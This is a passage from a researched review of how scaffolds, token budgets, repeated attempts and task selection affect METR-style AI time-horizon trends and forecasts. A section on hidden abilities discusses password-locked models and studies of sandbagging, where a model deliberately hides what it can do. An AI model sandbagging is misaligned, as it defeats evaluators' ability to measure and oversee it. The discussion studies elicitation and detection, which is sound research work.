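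Another objection in the same post does call the slope into question. METR has published descriptions of its tasks, and many in the one-to-four-hour range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. AI companies train their models for this kind of work anyway, for commercial reasons. If they have increasingly done so, horizons on METR's suite will have grown faster than general ability. METR's test with only private tasks partly answers this objection. Most models did about as well without the public tasks, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the trend, but training on similar problems could still have given models an advantage. A co-author of the METR paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people misread the chart.

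### Removing tasks

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor of one of METR's tasks reproduced the original trend and then repeated the analysis with some tasks left out. The contributor particularly distrusted the tasks whose length METR estimated without a successful timed attempt. METR paid contributors more if their testers reported longer times, and its data listed the easy version of this contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours.

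Leaving out the tasks with only estimated completion times made almost no difference. One likely reason is that AI systems at the time failed most of these tasks, so it hardly mattered whether METR had recorded 10 hours or 18. The contributor warned that this might change with better models. It has, because the best models now pass many of the longest tasks, most of which have only estimated times.

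The contributor next kept only the fully private tasks from HCAST. This moved the extrapolated date for AI systems doing month-long tasks from before 2030 to mid-2039. METR's researchers replied that the filter had removed nearly all the data needed to measure a slope. It left 32 of the 170 tasks, which makes the error bars about √(170/32) = 2.3 times as wide. It also removed the short tasks needed to measure models before GPT-4. The remaining models covered about two years instead of six, which widens the error bars on the slope by another factor of three, making them almost seven times as wide in total.

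When METR ran this analysis for the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for the date was early 2026 to mid-2047. This interval neither supports nor contradicts the main result. With METR's own short tasks restored, horizons doubled about every eight months, and the contributor revised the estimated date from 2039 to mid-2030.

In the same discussion, METR's researchers said they were most confident that growth on their tasks was roughly exponential, less confident in the precise doubling time, and least confident in the exact horizons.

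The April critique also argued that METR's confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish models that are obviously different. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although the models came out 15 months apart. A METR researcher replied that the differences between models are generally significant because the models attempt the same tasks. However, the researcher conceded the point about long tasks and said Opus 4.6's true horizon was beyond what the suite could accurately measure.

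### Other curves through the same points

A forecaster also has to decide whether growth is exponential. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four kinds of growth to the data from METR's new suite: exponential growth, two curves that can accelerate further, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts eventually differ by years. Assuming exponential growth, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate.

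Thomas Kwa of METR replied that adding data on models going back to 2019 would probably favour the exponential or something growing slightly faster. Moss added the older data and still found little difference in how well the curves fit. The longer record bends around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and no single smooth curve captures that bend well. Moss's finding therefore still limits what anyone can infer from the shape of the past trend.

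Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss thought METR had calculated the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, when users need the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a random task. For example, a model might have an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, 97% on an easier one and 33% on a harder one. Its average over the three would be only 70%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it.

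Kwa and Barry agreed that the average is the right measure, but replied that METR's method already comes close to it, because each curve is fitted to all the tasks at a given length, both hard and easy. Moss accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong. Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, which puts the error in the opposite direction from Moss's analysis. Barry suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because they mixed real differences in difficulty with errors in METR's estimated task lengths. Moss calculated that settling the dispute either way would change forecast dates by no more than about a year, because all the horizons would move together.

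Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) argued that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a curve of this kind put the inflection point far in the future.

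The two results differ partly because the analyses measure error differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 16² = 256 to the squared error, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold adds less than 0.1. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent models and hardly reflects the earlier growth from seconds to minutes.

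Later models have also exceeded the S-curve's predicted plateau. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. This one has its inflection point in mid-2025, when leading models had horizons of around two hours, so it should level off at roughly four hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is longer than that even under the harshest combination of corrections in the table, and in November 2026 METR found that growth on checkable tasks was still exponential.

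Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not as a forecast of their own. Their second model makes that case better. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its skill at extended reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, the other can keep the horizon growing, and the result looks like a steady exponential. If this is right, the growth since late 2024 came largely from reasoning, and extending the trend line assumes that another breakthrough will arrive before reasoning levels off too.

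## Experiments that change the scaffold, the prompts or the fine-tuning

The re-analyses all use the runs METR recorded, so they can show how uncertain a horizon is, but not how much better the same model would have done with another scaffold or a little more training. Measuring that requires running the model again.

### Changing one part of the setup

In these experiments, researchers keep the model and the tasks fixed and change one part of the setup. Other conditions have to stay the same too. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, fixes the exact version of the model, the software that serves it, the size of its context window and the deadline for each run. Prompts, tool formats and stopping rules belong to the scaffold, so they all change together when researchers swap one scaffold for another.

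*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested scaffold components separately by adding them one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from ProgramBench, which requires a model to recreate a whole program from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, the bare scaffold scored 42.9%. Tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points, and helper agents for analysis, testing and review added 5.9. Automatically shortening the record of earlier work lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. All the components together added 7.4 points, less than the sum of the two largest individual gains.

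These experiments compare two setups, neither of which is likely to be the best possible. A gain from a new scaffold therefore shows that the elicitation gap was at least that large, but there may still be a gap even if the new scaffold brings no gain.

### How a gap affects the trend

Let b(t) be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon that the best model at time t would reach with the best elicitation, and let g(t) be the elicitation gap, measured in doublings. The measured value is then

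m(t) = b(t) − g(t)

and its rate of growth is the growth of b minus the growth of g. If b rises by one doubling every D months and the gap stays constant, the measured curve has the correct slope but runs g × D months late. With a doubling time of six months, a constant gap of two doublings delays the curve by a year.

If the gap shrinks, the measured curve is too steep. Suppose the same gap of two doublings closes steadily over a year. The best attainable horizon doubles twice in that year, and the closing gap adds two more doublings, so the measured horizon doubles four times, or once every three months.

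| Month | Best attainable horizon | Gap | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 2 doublings | 1 hour |
| 6 | 8 hours | 1 doubling | 4 hours |
| 12 | 16 hours | none | 16 hours |
| 18 | 32 hours | none | 32 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | none | 64 hours |

A forecaster who extends the first year's trend will expect 256 hours at month 24, which is four times too high. The forecaster can't detect the error from the first year's data, because the measured points lie on a perfectly straight line. A widening gap would instead make measured growth too slow. If the gap grew by one doubling a year, the measured doubling time would be 12 months instead of six.

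Changes in elicitation can distort a one-year trend badly but a six-year trend only slightly. If the gap of two doublings had closed over six years instead of one, it would have raised the number of measured doublings from 12 to 14 and shortened the doubling time from 6 months to 5.1.

### METR's comparison with commercial scaffolds

METR makes most of its measurements with two general scaffolds of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, so METR's measurements might understate what the models can do.

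In February 2026, METR compared scaffolds on its new task suite. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the time horizons by bootstrap. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favoured METR's Triframe scaffold, but not significantly.

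METR also looked for reasons the commercial scaffolds might have done badly. It rescored some answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be gaining from extra tokens at the 8 million limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. Some of the remaining failures happened because the scaffolds were run without a user present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do further work.

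The comparison slightly favoured METR's scaffolds, because each model used the one of METR's two scaffolds that it seemed to do better with in preliminary tests: ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, although it doubted that using this model would more than double the horizon. On the trend since 2023, the horizon takes more than four months to double, so a difference that METR considers modest could still matter to a forecaster.

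METR had made similar checks before, which helps in judging the slope. It tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Opus 4, and it tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. None of these tests showed a major improvement. If commercial scaffolds' advantage over METR's had been growing steadily, it should have been visible by early 2026.

### Large effects on other benchmarks

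Two months before METR's comparison, the same model and commercial scaffold had produced a very different result on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers built to test many models under identical conditions. Their standard scaffold for CORE-Bench was CORE-Agent. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code instead, and the Princeton team confirmed his results in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

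| Model, in order of release | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

A forecaster with only the CORE-Agent scores would have concluded that progress had stalled after Opus 4.1. With Claude Code as the scaffold, the score rose 36 points from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. Correcting grading errors then raised Opus 4.5's score to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

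The benchmark has 45 tasks, and the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each of these scores. Opus 4.1 solved four more tasks with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, which could easily be luck. Opus 4.5 solved 19 tasks with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001). The team wasn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one.

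Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had already found large scaffold effects in the leaderboard's main paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, so the choice of scaffold could have determined which company's models scored higher.

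A scaffold can also make a large difference when the model is short of some resource. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time, which is very little for programming work. One version of the scaffold kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model repeated itself. The second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same change helped three other models. This kind of scaffold should matter less for models that can take in more text.

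Some of the largest published effects come from incomplete connections between a scaffold and the benchmark. In one comparison of five scaffolds, one scaffold's score rose from 19% to 73% once its connection was complete. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite this case as a warning that such studies partly measure how well each scaffold was connected to the benchmark.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

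Liu and Han also object that most comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so they can't show that changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the old one does. They ran seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent), and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same setup changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, averaged over four models, was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

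One of their results shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run of the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

In one exception, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. In another, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A scaffold's advantage with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will have an advantage with another.

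In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in other scaffolds as in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hardest tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about two points ahead, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Close tuning between model and scaffold has little effect on bug repair, though it may still explain the CORE-Bench result.

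Other recent studies find that the model matters more than the scaffold. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), scores ranged over 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold, but over only 4.9 points across five scaffolds with GPT-5.5 and 7.2 across three with Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because twelve results usually spread more widely than three or five. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. Those shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose, and the model's share will always be small when the three models compared are of similar strength.

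Scaffolds have a clearer effect on token use than on scores. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. Scores differed by at most 8 points, while the number of tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold.

A small change in scores can mean a large change in time horizon. On METR's old suite, the nine-point gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 corresponded to a threefold difference in horizon. At that rate, a scaffold that added three points would lengthen the horizon by about 44%, or half a doubling. Most scaffold comparisons are too small to detect a three-point difference. With the 445 tasks in Liu and Han's larger set, a single run of each scaffold reliably detects only differences of about five points or more.

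### Earlier estimates

In a 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least about 20.

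Encouraging a model to reason step by step improved performance on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold. An agent scaffold for writing code improved performance as much as a more than tenfold increase, but cost about 80 times as much to run. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gains were often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold, but did not improve results on many other language tests.

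Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results and had little confidence in any single figure. They also couldn't tell how the gains change as models get larger, which is the most important question for extrapolating a trend.

A few months later, METR (2024) measured the gains directly, using 195 tasks and several versions of GPT-4. The raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and act as an assistant, passed 5% of the tasks in METR's basic scaffold. The version from June 2023 passed 30%. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI's further training helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

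METR had spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so its true starting point was probably higher than 5%. METR also lacked full access to the model's weights and expected that further gains were possible. Still, the study suggests that the developer's training raises scores much more than anything testers add afterwards. Those gains appear as progress in models when scores are plotted by release date. Two popular open-source scaffolds of the time did worse than METR's basic one, so adding to a scaffold could also lower a score.

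### Models with hidden abilities

Researchers don't know the best score an ordinary model could reach, so they can't measure how far its observed score falls below that. To get a model with a known best score, they deliberately hide an ability by training the model to do badly on a type of task unless the prompt contains a certain password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the researchers then try to reach that score without the password.

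In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover abilities hidden behind a password, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. The hidden abilities were very hard to bring out by prompting, so a tester who tried only prompts would have found a low score and could have mistaken it for the model's limit.

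A method that works on one kind of hidden ability can fail on another. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a technique that changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. The technique did as well as fine-tuning on password-locked models but recovered nothing from models whose abilities the researchers had suppressed by circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal processing each time it runs.

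A low score is therefore weak evidence of an upper limit on a model's capability, especially if testers have tried only one method. The evidence is stronger if fine-tuning on good demonstrations also fails to raise the score, but demonstrations are hard to get for the tasks that matter most in forecasting. For METR's longest tasks, an expert would need several days to produce each demonstration.

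An artificially locked model's abilities are fully formed and a single condition unlocks them, whereas an ordinary model may fail for many small reasons. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately hides its abilities. These experiments show that large gaps are possible, but not how large the gap is for the models on a trend chart or whether it is changing.

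### Whether newer models need the scaffold less

Many researchers expect each new model to absorb what scaffolds used to provide. Developers train models on records of successful agent runs, so a model can learn to plan, check its work and recover from errors without a scaffold prompting it to. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model trained on such records fully absorbed a simple scaffold that undid one step at a time, at least on problems like those it had trained on. It only partly absorbed a scaffold that searched through many possible solutions.

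Data that Hu and colleagues collected from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard fit the view that the choice of scaffold matters less for stronger models. OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4. In their tests on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest.

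A trend measured with one simple scaffold can show faster progress than a trend measured with a better one. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 12 points in the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold, from 52.8% to 64.9%, but by only 4 points in the more elaborate OpenHands, from 66.4% to 70.4%. The gap shrank because the newer model benefited less from the elaborate scaffold. Using the same scaffold for every model therefore does not keep the elicitation gap constant.

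The opposing view is that a fixed scaffold increasingly understates what newer models can do. CORE-Bench is the clearest example, and Hu and colleagues found others. On ProgramBench, only the latest models consistently did better with OpenCode than with the simpler mini-SWE-agent, because weaker models couldn't make use of the more complicated scaffold. Training can also tie a model to particular tools. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

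The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Repairing a bug usually means changing a few functions, developers have trained their models on such work for years, and a strong model needs little more than a command line. Building a program from scratch leaves more room to improve results by organising the work better. The design of the fixed scaffold also matters, because a minimal one puts few constraints on how a new model works, while detailed instructions written for an older model can hinder it.

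The choice of pass mark can affect whether stronger models appear less sensitive to the scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds and compared each model's average score with how much its results varied between scaffolds. Stronger models varied less when a task counted as passed at 80% of full credit (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no relationship when a pass required full credit (+0.16). Stronger models may be able to do most of a task in any scaffold but still depend on the scaffold to complete it.

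The Center for AI Safety tests every model in one scaffold that provides only a command line (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*), while Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 (*SWE-bench Verified*). A forecaster who wants to use scores from before and after such an upgrade needs some models tested on both scaffolds, preferably an old model and a new one, since the upgrade may not help them equally.

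Old models can also improve after their release date. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models designed scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49% to about 76%. With the best of these scaffolds, it scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 did without one. If testers retest only their newest models with scaffolds like these, the trend they measure will be too steep.

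On METR's new suite, horizons doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, compared with every 197 days over the whole period since 2019. That is 4.1 doublings a year instead of 1.9. To explain all of this acceleration over the nearly two years up to Claude Opus 4.5, better elicitation would have had to close a gap between measured and true horizons of about four doublings, or nearly twentyfold. The GPT-4 version of November 2023, which had a measured horizon of 3.6 minutes, would then have had a true horizon of more than an hour.

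METR's scaffold experiments found no effect nearly that large. A twofold reduction in the gap is more plausible, and it would mean the true doubling time was 102 days rather than the measured 89. Better scaffolds may therefore have made the recent trend look somewhat steeper, but they are very unlikely to account for most of the acceleration.

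## Experiments that change the token budget or the number of attempts

Letting each run go on for longer can raise a score without any change to the model, scaffold or tasks. In a small example from *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model called Flash-Next had a limit of 115,000 output tokens and passed only one of 48 runs on tasks that involved building something, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. On two of the tasks, it passed one of eight runs under the original limit and all four runs when the limit was doubled. The instructions still stated the old limit, so the model hadn't planned for a longer run.

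Budgets matter more than they used to. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes how developers have shifted from scaling up training towards scaling up the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem.

Testers can use extra tokens for one longer run or for several separate runs. A longer run gives the model time to explore, and to find and fix its mistakes. Separate runs each start afresh, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

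### Budgets of up to 50 million tokens

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, measured the effect of much longer runs on cyber tasks, and AISI published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the cap it uses for its time horizons. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent. Runs this long produce more text than a model can read at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier text.

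In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each equal gain took a larger increase in tokens. In AISI's example, a model might go from 5% at two million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points for each. Another 25 points at the same rate would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but newer ones gained more. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

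AISI says there were enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. In a suite of about 70 tasks, 8% is five or six tasks. AISI also can't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used long runs, which suggests the model matters, but compaction may have helped some models more than others.

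A model that runs out of tokens might still have failed with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a set of security-competition problems, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. The effect of spending more also depends on the type of work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but more expensive runs didn't necessarily score higher on a test of defensive security work.

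### The problem with any single cap

A fixed cap on tokens or attempts treats all models alike but hides more of what the newest ones can do. If testers raise the cap over time, they see more of the newest models' ability, but the trend then also reflects the higher cap.

AISI published estimates in July 2026 that show the size of the problem. They are 80% time horizons for its short cyber tasks:

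| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier in mid-2026 | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A chart that used the small budget for the first row and the large budget for the second would show the horizon growing from 40 minutes to 14 hours, or 4.4 doublings. When both rows used the same budget, the horizon grew by 1.6 doublings with the small budget and 1.8 with the large one. More than half of the growth on the first chart would therefore come from the increase in budget.

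The choice of token cap affects the slope of the trend even when every model gets the same cap. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the low cap, as AISI had earlier estimated, they would double every 2.9 months at the high one. A fixed low cap therefore acts like an elicitation gap that widens with each new model. But the 14-hour horizon estimate exceeds the suite's longest task, at 12 hours, so the steeper trend depends partly on extrapolation.

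A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it with the time it takes a person. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. By this relationship, a budget 20 times as large should cover tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizons in the table grew only six- or sevenfold, so running out of tokens can't have been the models' only limitation.

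METR gives each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off. Claude Opus 4.5 got 8 million tokens and GPT-5 got 16 million. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got 32 million, because METR had to use an interface that made the scaffold consume more tokens per action. Unequal budgets matter little if every model's success rate really has levelled off, but token counts alone don't show which model had more opportunity to succeed.

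Models can rank differently depending on whether their budget is capped in dollars or tokens. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) limited spending to a few dollars per task. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly under that limit because its tokens cost more than other models' and more than half of its runs hit the limit. With a large enough budget, it could achieve the best results.

Plotting each model's score against its budget would settle much of this. If the curve has levelled off, a larger budget would hardly change the score. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound. Comparing whole curves also shows whether a new model reaches the old model's scores with fewer tokens or solves tasks that the old model couldn't solve at any budget tested.

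In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared successive models using one scaffold. Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis. The researchers recommend comparing models at the same token budgets, across a wide range, because testing only at a low budget can miss much of this progress.

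Researchers usually produce such curves from long runs, counting any run that hadn't succeeded by a given point as a failure at that budget. But an agent that knew it had only a tenth of the tokens might have worked differently. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that cutting runs short gives results comparable to separate tests at each budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later.

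### Software tasks

AISI reported in July that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues studied budgets larger than those testers already use. The table shows the average gains they found for six models and the calculated gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest tested | Gain (points) | Per tenfold increase |
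|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets beyond the usual levels would improve scores little on either software benchmark. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, but on TerminalBench the gain was small mainly because the budget grew by only about a third. TerminalBench scores were rising with budget almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. Both rates are uncertain, because the TerminalBench budgets covered such a short range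 and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems.

METR's software results are closer to those for SWE-Bench Pro. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond five million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from a larger budget in METR's scaffold comparison. Models can make use of far more tokens on larger projects. AISI reports that on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. Budget growth therefore probably explains little of METR's trend up to late 2025, but it could matter more as testers add tasks that take people weeks.

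### Many attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts (p = 0.3), the chance that it fails all ten (k = 10) is 0.7^10, or about 3%. It therefore has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula applies to a single task with a fixed success rate, not to an average over different tasks. A model that averages 30% on ten tasks might always pass three and always fail seven, in which case ten attempts at each would still leave it at 30%. The agent mentioned earlier passed 34% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt and 53% at least once in five attempts, whereas the formula would have predicted 87%. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always failed some tasks near its horizon, and more attempts at those would probably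 have made little difference.

Attempts at the same task can also affect one another or share a fault. If the test environment is broken, every attempt may fail for the same reason. In one *CyberGym-E2E* experiment, agents that had failed received a summary of their run and targeted feedback before trying again. This raised success rates by five to seven points, but the second attempt was not independent of the first, and the gain reflects the feedback as well as the extra attempt.

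McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. At the largest budgets, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added only three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and six on TerminalBench. On these three benchmarks, one long run did better until the total budget was close to the maximum. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

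All these figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but a user has to know which attempt that was. Programming tests and security challenges often provide a way to check each answer. For other work, somebody has to choose among the answers. METR's review cites an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2024) in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic checker, common ways of picking an answer, such as taking the most frequent one, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

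Even a fairly good checker limits the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. If 30% of attempts are correct, the accepted answer is right 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. If only 1% are correct, this falls to 9%. A checker's accuracy therefore matters most for hard tasks, where more attempts seem to offer the largest gains.

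Noisy scores cause a similar error. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress when METR tracked the best result so far, because the agents had kept lucky measurements. Neither model's final version beat the starting program when METR tested it again.

Telling a model whether its answer is right also changes what a test measures. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and by nine without it. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks.

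### The cost of a longer horizon

Irregular proposed comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $40. If a larger budget raises the cost per attempt to $10 and the success rate to 30%, each success costs $33. If spending $30 per attempt raises the rate only to 36%, each success costs $83. On their difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success similarly fell as budgets rose, then climbed again as agents continued with runs they couldn't rescue.

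Forecasters need to know whether progress depends on spending more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimated how fast scores rose with and without holding constant the cost of running the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose about half as fast at constant cost. Holding cost constant made much less difference on SWE-bench Verified, though the paper had only 21 price observations for that benchmark. The cost of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, while the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. A budget that is unusually large one year may therefore be typical the next.

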